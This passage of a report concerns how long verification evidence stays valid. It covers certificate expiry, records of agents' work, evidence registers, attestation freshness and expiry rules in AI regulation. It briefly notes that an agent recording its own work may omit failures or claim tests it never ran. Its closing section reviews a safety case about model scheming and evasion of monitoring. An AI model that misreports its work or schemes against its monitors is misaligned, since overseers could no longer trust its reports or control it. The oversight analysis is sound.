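| 30 to 90 days | 31 of 40 (78%) | 62% to 88% | 81% |
| Over 90 days | 39 of 57 (68%) | 56% to 79% | 60% |

The biggest mismatch is among the newest answers, where about 11 of 12 should have held but only 8 did. One explanation is that some answers change much faster than others. The number of entries in a log may change within hours, while the options of a mature tool may stay the same for years. The fast-changing answers would fail almost at once, and those left would look very durable. If so, a single recheck interval would be too long for some claims and too short for others. But the evidence for this comes mainly from these 12 answers.

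The data don't rule out a real decline either. Of the answers up to 90 days old, 75% held, compared with 68% of older ones. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a rise of 10 percentage points to a fall of 23. The overall share that held, 72%, is also uncertain because it excludes 22 cases in which the folder where the command originally ran no longer existed. Counting those as changes would reduce the share to 60%.

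Monperrus excluded every probe that needed the network, so his result is little evidence about hosted models and web pages, where changes are hardest to see. All the data also come from one researcher's computer. He also ran the tests of projects written entirely by agents. All five suites that could run passed, up to seven weeks after the last edit, but five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

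Samples like these can give a rough rate for similar claims, which is often enough for the square-root formula. They can't give the rate for a different kind of claim, so the shop should keep its own records. It should also be careful about inferring a low rate from a quiet period. If it sees no change in its refund model for 100 days, *r* could still be as high as 0.03, because at that rate 100 quiet days would happen about 5% of the time. The best interval would then be 5.2 days, even shorter than before.

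### Expiry and revocation on the web

Website certificates use both expiry dates and revocation to end a claim. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. Certificate authorities issue certificates, and browsers use them to confirm that they have reached the real site. Anyone who has the matching private key can impersonate the site while the certificate is valid, so the certificate becomes dangerous if someone steals the key, the domain changes owner, or the site leaves a hosting company that still holds the key.

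Revocation should be the better remedy because it can take effect as soon as somebody discovers the problem, but it works only if that person tells the certificate authority, the authority acts, and the revocation reaches the browser. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues noted in *Stale TLS Certificates* (2023) that Chrome and Edge did not check ordinary website certificates for revocation, partly because the lookups slow down browsing and reveal which sites people visit. Firefox and Safari did check, but usually accepted the certificate if they got no response. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore block the lookup and keep using a revoked certificate.

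The earlier steps fail as well. For *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (2026), Ferry, Valadon and colleagues searched for certificates whose private keys had leaked onto two public software-sharing sites. They found 2,622 that were still valid in September 2025, counting one per key, and only 80 that had been revoked. They sent more than 4,300 emails to warn the owners, but only 9% of the organisations they contacted replied. They then asked the certificate authorities to revoke the certificates. By January 2026, 484 of the 2,622 (18%) had the status "revoked" and 1,534 (59%) "expired". Some of the expired ones may have been revoked first, because the checking tool looks at the expiry date first. Even so, expiry ended many certificates whose owners had never responded.

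Revocation has improved since then in some browsers. Firefox now downloads a compact list of revoked certificates, about 300 kilobytes a day, so it no longer has to send a query for each site. The list still doesn't help if nobody reports the leak.

An expiry date works even if nobody notices the problem. Ma and colleagues studied certificates that had become dangerous in one of three ways and calculated how much of the dangerous time a shorter lifetime would have removed. The maximum lifetime was then 398 days.

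| What went wrong | Happened more than 90 days after issue | Dangerous time removed by a 90-day limit | Dangerous time removed by a 45-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain got a new owner | 56% | 87% | 97% |
| The site left its hosting company | 49.5% | 75% | 98% |
| Somebody else obtained the key | 1% | 75% | 90% |

Almost all the key compromises in the data happened within 90 days of the certificate being issued. A 90-day limit on certificate life would have prevented hardly any of them, but it would have ended them much sooner. This early clustering is also a clear exception to the constant rate, which would have spread the compromises more evenly over the certificates' lives.

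Partly because of this research, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes a certificate as a statement about one point in time, which becomes less likely to match reality as time passes. It also argues that browsers enforce expiry dates far more reliably than revocation. No member voted against the ballot, though five certificate authorities abstained. Under the schedule in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025), the maximum fell from 398 to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

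Some authorities are moving faster. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, has issued 90-day certificates since 2015. According to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), the default lifetime will drop to 64 days on 10 February 2027, and customers can already choose six-day certificates. The default is due to reach 45 days by February 2028.

Expiry and revocation work best together. If people reliably report and act on three quarters of the harmful changes, scheduled checks only have to catch the remaining quarter. In the formula, *r* falls to a quarter of its original value and the best interval doubles, from 6.3 to 12.6 days for the refund model. If people catch only 3% of the changes, roughly the share of leaked keys that had led to revocation before the researchers stepped in, the interval barely changes.

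### When renewal is automatic

A 47-day limit means about eight renewals a year, which is too many to do comfortably by hand. Let's Encrypt originally chose 90 days to encourage automation while leaving manual renewal possible, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Automation keeps a site from failing when somebody forgets a renewal date, but it can also renew a certificate that should lapse. An owner who renews by hand would probably stop when planning to sell the domain, as Ma and colleagues point out, whereas a forgotten program may renew the certificate just before the sale.

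The leaked keys are a worse case, because automatic renewal checks that the applicant controls the domain but not that the private key is still secret. The owner can reuse the same key, so a certificate can get a new date after its key has leaked. Ferry and colleagues found one leaked key that was used in 4,614 certificates over three years. That count is extreme and includes preliminary versions of certificates, but about a fifth of the valid certificates with keys leaked on GitHub used a key that had been public for two years or more.

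Ferry and colleagues recommend a new key at every renewal and a shared list of leaked keys for authorities to check before issuing a certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's ballot also limits how long authorities can reuse an old proof that somebody controls a domain. The maximum age of that proof is currently 398 days and will eventually fall to 10. Without such a rule, an authority could issue a new 47-day certificate based on a check from the previous year.

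The shop could make the same mistake by having a program rerun outdated refund tests every week and put a new date on the report. Even good tests are of little use if nobody reads the results, which is a real risk when 88% of them are uneventful. Suppose a failed test goes unread for ten days. The claim is then unsound about 21% of the time instead of 6%, and the average loss rises from 6 to 21 euros a day. Testing more often can't make up for the delay, which would cost about 17 euros a day even with continuous testing.

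## What an oversight record should contain

Someone deciding in September whether to rely on a check from March usually has only the record to go by. The agent's session has ended, and the developer who approved the patch may have left the company. If the record contains only "All tests pass, 1 March", the reader can't tell what the tests covered, which software they ran on or whether anything has changed since.

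### A complete record of the currency repair

The table shows a first entry for the shop's repaired conversion function, with invented details, and the problem that each missing field would cause.

| Field | Entry of 1 March 2026 | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | For positive amounts, the conversion function rounds exact half-cents up | Readers assume that the check also covered refunds |
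| Check | The project's 48 tests, including 2.345 and 2.365 euros | Nobody can repeat the check or see how weak it was |
| Result | 48 passed at the first attempt, none skipped; full log attached | "Passed" may hide skipped tests or repeated attempts |
| Pinned versions | Fingerprints of the code, tests and base image; rounding library 3.4.1; saved copy of the official rule | Nobody can tell whether today's system is the one the tests ran on |
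| Conditions | Isolated machine, 4 GB of memory, no network, fixed exchange rates | A later failure may come from a different machine |
| Evidence date | 1 March 2026, 14:05 UTC | An old result looks new when somebody copies it into a June report |
| Declared dependencies | The function, the rounding library, the official rule, the exchange-rate file | A change goes by without an alert |
| Review date | 1 June 2026 | Nobody looks for changes that raised no alert |
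| Expiry date | 1 September 2026 | If everybody forgets the review, the result counts for ever |
| Invalidating events | An edit to the function, a new library version, a new rule, a confirmed customer complaint | The team argues about each change afterwards, or ignores it |
| Owner | The head of the payments team | Alerts reach nobody in particular |
| Decisions that rest on it | Release of the function on the live website | If the claim fails, nobody knows what else to reconsider |

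Even a claim about one line of arithmetic needs careful wording. "Rounds half-cents up" is clear for a price of 2.345 euros, but a refund of −2.345 could become −2.34 or −2.35, depending on whether "up" means towards the larger number or away from zero. The entry covers only positive amounts, so refunds need a separate claim and test.

The result should separate a finding about the function from a failure of the check. If the test machine runs out of memory, the entry should read "check did not finish", because the function may be fine. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) proposes a format for signed verification results with four outcomes: verified, contradicted, indeterminate and not evaluated. An extra code marks any outcome caused by a fault in the checking tool. As an example of what happens without this distinction, Krausz describes a monitoring service that received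 3,008 refusals from a website over 19 days, while another service that visited the same page once a day received none. The refusals were all "too many requests" responses, caused by how often the first service visited.

Pinned versions and declared dependencies overlap but have different uses. The pins let a reader rebuild the tested system or compare it with the current one. The dependencies determine which changes should raise an alert. The shop pins its base image to be able to repeat the run, but it may not want an alert every time the image changes.

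On the review date, a person considers whether the evidence is still good enough, but the evidence stops counting on the expiry date whether or not anyone has looked at it.

### Updating the record after a library change

On 12 May the shop upgrades the library to version 4.0.0, which rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit. The developers add new entries rather than change the status in the old one, so that the record still shows why the function was released in March.

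| Date | What happened | New evidence | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent repairs the function and the shop releases it | 48 of 48 tests pass with library 3.4.1 | Supported |
| 8 May | The accountants approve April's sales figures, relying on the claim | None | Supported |
| 12 May, 09:00 | The live website switches to library 4.0.0 | None | Unknown |
| 13 May, 11:00 | The owner reruns the tests with library 4.0.0 | 46 pass and 2 fail; 2.345 becomes 2.34 and 2.365 becomes 2.36 | False |
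| 13 May, 15:00 | A developer makes the function request "half up" explicitly, a colleague reviews the edit, and the shop releases it | 48 of 48 tests pass with the new code and library 4.0.0 | Supported |

The last row stands for a new entry with all twelve fields, including a new review date (13 August) and expiry date (13 November).

A reader in July can see from this history that the website rounded wrongly for 30 hours, and can list the payments from that period. The approval of April's figures stands, because the shop used library 3.4.1 throughout April. If the developers had overwritten the March entry with "false", April's figures would have looked doubtful too. If they had waited and replaced it with the new "supported", the record would not show the 30 hours of wrong rounding.

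The shop can make secret rewriting harder by storing a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one. If someone then edits the March entry, it will no longer match the fingerprint stored in the entry of 8 May. Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, proposes such a chain for records of agents' actions. The chain doesn't stop someone who controls every copy from rewriting all the entries, or from showing different histories to different people. To guard against that, the shop can regularly deposit the latest fingerprint in a public log. Each deposit would show that the history existed on that date, but not that it was accurate.

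### The Evidence Validity Register

The shop's developers decided for themselves that the library upgrade invalidated the March evidence. Srivastava's *R-BED*, published in November 2026, proposes general rules for such decisions. Its Evidence Validity Register has much the same fields as the record above, plus a statement of uncertainty and the reassessment required after a change. *R-BED* also labels each component that a piece of evidence depends on as critical, relevant or peripheral to that evidence. When a component changes, the label and the size of the change determine what to do.

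| Size of the change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (very small) | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"No effect" means somebody only notes the change. "Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may base a new decision on the evidence until the test has run again, although an existing approval can continue until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports its claim. Srivastava offers these settings as defaults that organisations may tighten.

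In the shop's record, the library is a critical dependency and version 4.0.0 is a major change, so the table marks the claim "invalid". But the library's developers choose its version numbers. If they had regarded the new rounding as a correction and released it as 3.4.2, the table would have required only a review, and a person skimming the release notes might have missed the change. If the shop had also labelled the library "relevant", the claim would have stayed "supported" while the website rounded wrongly.

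A tool that compares fingerprints marks evidence as stale after any change to a listed dependency, however small. The register requires fewer rechecks because it allows people to keep using some evidence after such a change, but this relies on somebody's judgement that the change probably doesn't matter.

The register has further rules about claims and approvals.

- If the evidence for a claim becomes invalid, the claim returns to "unresolved". If it needs a retest, the claim keeps its status until the deadline but can't justify giving the system more authority.
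- Whenever evidence behind an approval becomes invalid or needs a retest, the people who gave the approval must review it. The register doesn't make the decision for them.
- If a record lists no dependencies, every change larger than a patch calls for a retest, because nobody can show that the evidence is unaffected.
- A supported claim with serious potential consequences needs at least one record in the register, and expired evidence can't support it.
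- An authorization may not outlast its evidence.

Under the last rule, an approval that rests on three results expiring on 1 September, 15 October and 1 December must end by 1 September. Without the rule, a manager could approve a system for a year based on a test result that is valid for three months. But expiry dates are optional in the register, and the rule can't limit an approval whose evidence has none. For those cases, *R-BED* suggests a separate maximum of 90 to 365 days, depending on the stakes.

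### A refund agent gets a new model

Srivastava illustrates the register with an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds up to a limit. The main claim is that a check on the company's server rejects refunds above the limit, whatever the model produces. In the first test, none of 25 forced attempts succeeds, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to 13.7%. This is above the company's 10% maximum, so the claim stays unresolved. After the company adds an independent authorization service, a reviewer from outside the development team tries 60 times and fails each time. The upper bound is now 6.0%, so the claim counts as supported. The company approves a 30-day trial on 5% of customer requests.

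Suppose the company then replaces the model with a very different one. The table shows how this affects four pieces of evidence and which labels the default rules imply.

| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Effect of a major model change |
|---|---|---|
| Test of refunds above the limit | Critical | Invalid |
| Drill for the monitoring team | Peripheral | Review |
| Test that customers can't see each other's data | Relevant | Retest |
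| Drill on how fast monitoring detects a problem | None declared | No effect |

The main claim returns to "unresolved", and the people who approved the trial have to review it. The claim about customers' data keeps its status until the retest deadline. The company avoids repeating two drills that probably have little to do with the model.

The result depends heavily on the labels, which are debatable. The testers forced requests through a test copy of the payment gateway, and the check is supposed to work independently of the model, so someone could argue that the model is only a peripheral dependency of the refund test. The same change would then require a review, and the main claim would remain supported. Srivastava chose the labels to reproduce a table from an earlier specification, so the example can't show whether people would choose sensible ones. The trial's approval is also stricter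 than the register, because any new model version ends the approval, even a patch for which the register would require only a review.

Nobody has yet run any of the studies proposed to test the method. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses that researchers would need to test, including whether teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost. The only software for the register is a short script that recalculates the invented example.

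The register also doesn't model many small changes adding up. If each patch to a relevant dependency has a 0.5% chance of breaking the claim, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 patches does so is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Each patch by itself has "no effect" under the default rules, so it would not trigger an alert. Srivastava recommends that organisations set a limit on accumulated changes. With a retest after every ten patches, the chance of a break between tests would be about 5%. Comparing the current version with the tested version, instead of with last week's, also helps because a hundred small edits can add up to a major one.

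### Timestamps, challenge numbers and epoch markers

A record can pass through many hands, so organisations often add a digital signature. The signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact content and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the content is still true, and engineers have developed several ways to limit how old the content can be.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes three. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as an informational document, not a standard. It concerns remote attestation, in which one computer proves to another what state it is in. For instance, the shop's payment server might refuse to deal with a refund agent until the agent's computer has proved which software it is running.

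**Timestamps.** The agent's computer includes the time in its signed statement. The server accepts the statement if

present time − time of the statement < maximum age.

Both sides need clocks they can trust. The protected part of a processor that signs such statements often has no clock of its own, so it must rely on an outside clock that an attacker might change.

**Challenge numbers.** The server sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the agent's computer includes it in the signed reply. A copy of last week's reply would contain the wrong number, so the server knows that the signature is new. This works without synchronised clocks, but the content can be older than the signature. If the computer recorded its software version when it started up three weeks ago, it can sign that old value seconds after receiving the challenge. An appendix to the IETF document therefore adds two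 intervals:

(time since the server sent the challenge) + (time between recording the value and signing it) < maximum age.

If a reply arrives after two seconds but contains a three-week-old value, the sum is about three weeks, which exceeds a limit of a few hours. The server has to trust the agent's computer to report the value's age correctly.

**Epoch markers.** A central service regularly sends a new identifier to everybody, and each statement includes the latest one. If the service sends one every ten minutes and the server accepts only the current and previous identifiers, a statement with an older one is out of date. Many computers can share an identifier, so the server doesn't have to remember a separate number for each. But an attacker who delays the identifiers on their way to the server can make it accept old statements as fresh. RFC 9334 calls these identifiers "epoch IDs". *Epoch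 Markers*, a later IETF working group draft by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), is the source of the term "epoch markers" and compares them to the ticks of a shared clock.

None of the three methods can guarantee that a statement is still true when someone reads it, because the computer's state may change immediately after signing. They only keep the time between signing and reading short enough for the reader's purpose.

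Some signed formats leave that limit to the reader. SLSA is a framework for protecting software from tampering while developers build and distribute it. SLSA's *Verification summary* is a signed statement that a particular file passed a particular policy. It has required fields for the verifier, the time of verification, the policy and the result, and it identifies the file by its fingerprint. It has no standard field for an expiry date, though producers may add fields of their own. A summary can go out of date even though the file stays the same, because the policy may change or somebody may later discover a security hole in the file. A company that relies on these summaries therefore has to set its own maximum age.

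### A valid signature on an old statement

Suppose the shop signed its entry of 1 March, and a colleague finds it on 20 May. The signature is valid and the content is accurate, since the tests passed with library 3.4.1. But the shop has since changed the library and the function, so the entry provides no evidence about the current website. If a server signed the same entry again on 20 May, the new signature would still cover the old test run.

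*Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, separates the conclusions that people might draw from a valid signature. A program must first check that the signed record is genuine, then whether it concerns the intended action and whether the evidence meets the requirement at the time of the decision. Whether to permit the action is a separate decision. On 20 May, the shop's March entry would pass the first check but fail the requirement for current evidence.

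Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF, and they expire after six months unless the author updates them. The drafts by Krausz and Msebenzi are individual submissions, and the IETF has adopted neither as a standard. Krausz's current version expires on 4 April 2027 and Msebenzi's on 29 January 2027.

Krausz's format is for checking a factual claim before an agent acts on it. A signed receipt contains the outcome of the check, the rule for turning it into "act" or "halt", and, optionally, fingerprints of the sources. A receipt can go out of date in three separate ways. The signature can expire, the verifier may need recalibrating against known answers, and the sources may be old. Old sources can still be used to review a past action, but they must not be used to permit a new one. Likewise, in the shop's record, the March evidence still explains why the accountants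 approved April's figures, but it can't justify a release in June.

Krausz measures the age of sources from when they were retrieved, not from a validity period the issuer chooses. This prevents an issuer from declaring old sources good for another year, but the retrieval time is still the issuer's assertion. Readers also can't tell from the receipt whether the issuer left out an inconvenient source. The draft's example receipt has an issue date of 31 May 2025 but sources from 1 September 2026, presumably because Krausz updated only part of the example. A signature would protect both dates from later changes, but it wouldn't make them consistent.

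A verifier can also sign a wrong conclusion. In May 2026, an earlier version of Krausz's verifier scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark.

Msebenzi's format records what an agent did, including the tool it used, fingerprints of the input and result, and the decision. The company running the agent signs the record. Msebenzi notes that a reader can detect changes made after signing, but not a false entry that the company signed. A genuine record can also describe a harmful or incorrect result, and no outside party confirms its timestamps.

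Msebenzi distinguishes an invalid record, which fails a check against an available key, from an unverifiable one, which can't be checked. A reader who can't find the public key shouldn't conclude that somebody has tampered with the record. Companies should keep their old public keys available for as long as people may need to check the records, because even a valid record can't be verified without its key.

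### Dependencies that nobody listed

Signatures and dates can't make up for a missing dependency. If the shop had left the exchange-rate file off its list, the claim would stay marked "supported" whatever happened to the file.

*R-BED* treats an undeclared dependency as a defect in the record, but its rule helps only when the record lists no dependencies at all. Such a record must be retested after any minor change. A record that lists nine of its ten dependencies looks much more reliable, but the rule doesn't require a retest after a minor change to the tenth.

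Building the list automatically during the check reduces omissions, but someone still has to add things the check never reads, such as the official rule. When the shop discovers a missing dependency, it should search its other records for the same gap, because whoever or whatever produced that list probably produced others. *R-BED* similarly requires every failure to lead to at least one change in how the organisation evaluates the system, such as invalidating existing evidence.

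### Agents that record their own work

If the agent that repaired the function also writes the record, it may leave out a failed attempt, describe a test it didn't run or make the claim broader than the evidence allows. Someone reading the record in September could not tell. Having the program that runs the tests automatically record the result, versions and time is safer. The agent can still propose the wording of the claim and the list of dependencies for someone else to confirm, but it should not be able to edit earlier entries.

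*R-BED* grades evidence by how independent its producer is, from the team that built the system to an outside party with no commercial interest in the result. Claims with serious potential consequences can't rest only on evidence from the builders, and whoever approves the system must not be responsible for its evaluation or business use. An agent testing its own patch belongs at the bottom of this scale. A second agent running the same model is probably not much better, since it may make the same mistakes. Even independent evidence can be wrong, because an outsider can run a poor test.

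Missing entries are harder to notice than false ones. If the recording program crashes during a refund, the history looks as though the refund never happened. Msebenzi therefore requires that recording failures be visible. The company can decide whether the agent then stops or continues, but it must not ignore the gap.

### Renewal without checking

The quickest way to deal with an approaching expiry date is to replace it with a later one. In *R-BED*, renewing an approval means issuing a new one, which must also expire no later than its evidence. This stops a manager from extending only the approval, but the manager could still give the old evidence a later expiry date too. The shop's software could prevent this by accepting a new expiry date for evidence only with the log of a new run.

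Reviews based on human judgement are harder to control. A reviewer who approves almost everything within seconds probably isn't reading it. *R-BED* recommends planting known errors among the normal cases and counting how many the reviewers catch under a realistic workload. The shop could, for example, plant a record whose library version doesn't match the live website. Small tests provide only limited reassurance. If reviewers catch all ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate still extends down to 69%.

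### Too many alerts

Careful records can generate more alerts than people can handle. If 200 records depend on one library, a minor update could produce 200 requests for review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 33 hours, and people with that much to review are likely to approve requests without reading them.

Many of these alerts concern the same question, so one developer can examine the update once and apply the conclusion to every record that uses the library in the same way. If a test takes only seconds, it is more efficient to rerun it automatically after every change and alert the owner only when it fails. The owner can then spend the time saved on reviews that need a person.

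If there is still too much to do, *R-BED* ranks the work mainly by the seriousness of the possible harm and reserves some capacity for random audits. The remaining items go on a list for the managers responsible, who can provide more staff or restrict the system. Nobody may lower an item's priority just to shorten the list. A claim that nobody has had time to monitor counts as unresolved, even if no one has complained.

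## How laws, standards and laboratories limit the life of a claim

The shop chose the review date, the expiry date and the invalidating events in its own record. For many claims about AI, a law, a technical standard or a company's safety policy sets them instead. Some of these rules end a claim after a fixed period, some after a certain kind of change, and some when a measurement reaches a threshold.

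| Rule | What ends the old result's validity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools | One year since the last bias audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Certificates under the EU AI Act | At most four or five years | Duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315, on large AI developers | A new independent audit each year | Takes effect in January 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
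| "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | Same dates as the certificates |
| The US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans for medical devices | A change outside the authorised plan | In use |
| DO-330, on aviation software tools | A change to the tool, or to its surroundings unless the applicant shows they are equivalent | In use |
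| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | A test result too close to a dangerous capability | Part of its safety framework |
| Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research | Progress twice as fast because of AI | Met in November 2026, according to Anthropic |

An amendment postponed the EU's original dates, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois audits as the first annual audits that any US state has required of large AI developers.

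### Fixed periods

Suppose the shop opens a branch in New York City and uses software to rank job applicants. Local Law 144 allows this only if an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year and the shop has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the software selects from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75.

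The law sets no minimum ratio, so the audit measures the ratios but doesn't certify that the software is fair. The law also doesn't require a new audit when the software changes. If the vendor replaces the underlying model the day after the audit, the shop can rely on the old ratios for almost a year, although they describe a different model. Software that never changes also needs a new audit after a year, which may be useful because the applicants may have changed.

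A date is easy to check, but someone still has to check it. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The EU AI Act allows certificates to last much longer, up to five years for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, and up to four years for systems on a separate list of sensitive uses. Renewal requires a new assessment, and the inspection body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it early. But the Act lets providers of most systems on the sensitive list, including hiring tools, assess their own systems, and a self-assessment doesn't produce a certificate. A hiring tool that needs a new audit every year in New York could therefore be used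 in the EU under a self-assessment with no expiry date.

One year is already long for claims about what the best models can do. The claim that AI could not do ARC-AGI-3 was out of date within six months. An Illinois audit could describe a developer's safety procedures accurately and still predate several generations of its models. Four years may be reasonable for a system that stays the same in a stable setting, but the maximum doesn't depend on how fast the underlying technology changes.

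### Changes that end an assessment

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count.

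A new purpose is usually easy to recognise. If the shop's vendor starts selling its hiring software to banks for credit decisions, the old assessment doesn't cover that use. The effect of a new model on compliance is harder to judge. The vendor may not know whether accuracy has fallen until it retests the system, so it needs some of the results of a reassessment to decide whether one is due. If another company hosts the model and updates it without notice, the vendor may not know that the model has changed.

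The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new authorisation when a manufacturer makes a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, even if nobody has shown that it does. Manufacturers that want to retrain their software often would have to apply frequently. Congress therefore gave the FDA the power in 2022 to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

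A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the program still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that detects 92% to hospitals without a new application, but not one that detects 88%. To make the program look for tumours as well, the manufacturer has to apply again.

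This removes much of the uncertainty in the EU's definition, because the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the test before either knows the result. But a plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If a hospital starts treating much older patients, the software may become less accurate even though no one has modified it, and monitoring has to catch that.

### DO-330 and the burden of proof

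Aviation deals directly with changes whose effect is uncertain. Developers of aircraft software use other programs as tools, for instance to check whether their tests have exercised every part of the code. To rely on such a tool without checking its output by other means, they must qualify it, which means showing that it is fit for that use. The standard for doing this is DO-330, which aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept.

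Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises what happens when a developer wants to reuse an earlier qualification.

- If the tool, its requirements, its documentation and its surroundings are all the same, the qualification still holds.
- If only the surroundings have changed, it holds as long as the applicant demonstrates that the new ones are equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply.
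- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant has to requalify it, but an analysis of the change can show which parts of the old evidence remain good.

In the second case, the qualification lapses by default. Suppose a team moves its coverage checker to a new operating system and nobody knows whether the results are the same. Even if the authority has found no fault, the team can't rely on the tool until it shows that there isn't one.

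According to Zietsman, a change to a tool matters if it affects the relationship between the tool's output and the safety objectives it supports. A small change can therefore matter more than a large one. A redesigned menu probably doesn't affect that relationship, but one altered line in the code that counts tests might. This criterion is better than how much the version number changed, though it takes more work to apply.

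Zietsman argues for applying the same default to the documents that govern AI systems, such as a company's AI policy or the standing instructions it gives an agent. He concedes that aviation's methods don't transfer to AI systems themselves, because developers can't trace a neural network's behaviour line by line to a set of requirements. But a written instruction stays the same until somebody edits it, and a reviewer can check whether it contains what it should. Zietsman wants each document to name the events that end its validity, the longest time it can go without a review, and the person responsible for starting one. People tend to treat a document that lacks these details as valid for ever.

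Zietsman reports that no standard or regulation he examined, in aviation and eight other sectors, requires this of AI governance documents. A companion study found that 37% of such documents fell below a quality threshold. That threshold comes from his own framework, so the figure measures how many documents omit what he considers necessary and is weak evidence of how many caused problems. He describes the link to DO-330 as an analogy, and nobody has yet shown that documents with expiry conditions lead to safer systems.

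The analogy is most useful if the language model counts as part of the document's surroundings. The shop's instruction "Refuse refunds above 200 euros" may stay the same for years, but a new model may follow it less reliably. Under DO-330's default, the shop would have to show that the instruction still works with the new model before relying on it. The drawback is that the shop would have to run a test after every unexplained update by the model's provider, because it has no other way to show that the updated model is equivalent to the old one.

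A staleness rule also can't fix mistakes that were in a document from the start, like many of those in Ghimire and Damian's context files.

### Safety findings that cover future models

AI companies often train several versions of a model between full rounds of safety tests, so they need a way to decide whether an old finding applies to a newer version.

One approach is to limit a finding by capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February 2026 report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. In an earlier report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its finding about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1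 also applied to future models within a stated scope. Neither finding has an end date, but somebody has to judge whether a new model falls within the limit.

Google DeepMind's framework leaves a safety margin. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do serious harm without extra protection, and sets a lower alert threshold for each. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the critical level either.

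The reasoning can be written as a formula. If *C* is the critical score on some test, *g* the fastest plausible gain per month and *T* the number of months until the next test, the alert threshold should be no higher than

*A* = *C* − *gT*.

In an invented example, the critical score is 80, models gain at most 3 points a month, and tests take place every six months. The alert threshold is 80 − (6 × 3) = 62. If a model scores 60 today, its successor could score at most 78 by the next test, which is still below the critical score.

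If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the successor could pass 80 in just over three months, while the old finding still officially covers it. The company would have to halve the interval between tests or lower the threshold to 44. The finding would still be true of today's model, but the assumption used to extend it to later models would be wrong.

The margin also holds only if the test measures the model's full ability. If better tools or more thinking time would have added 25 points, the model that scored 60 was already above the critical level.

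### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines how long one such finding should last. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model could do this only if it was as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled people and also had situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and how its developers monitor it. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

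Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Bloomfield, had helped devise. They recommend that reviewers ask developers how long a safety case remains valid and why. They also want the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Their reason is specific to AI. An AI developer works hard to make its models more aware of their situation because this makes them more useful, whereas a bridge's owner doesn't try to make the bridge heavier. Some of the skills behind stealth are useful too. The developer is therefore building abilities that the safety case relies on the model not having. It could state the condition that would end the safety case in one sentence, such as "This case no longer holds if a model solves two of these situational-awareness tasks."

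This end condition works only if severe harm requires both abilities, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that it does. They point to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth. Both were accidents, whereas the safety case is about deliberate deception. But if a model with access to the same kind of system could do similar damage with one ordinary-looking change, it could be dangerous while staying below the alert threshold for stealth.

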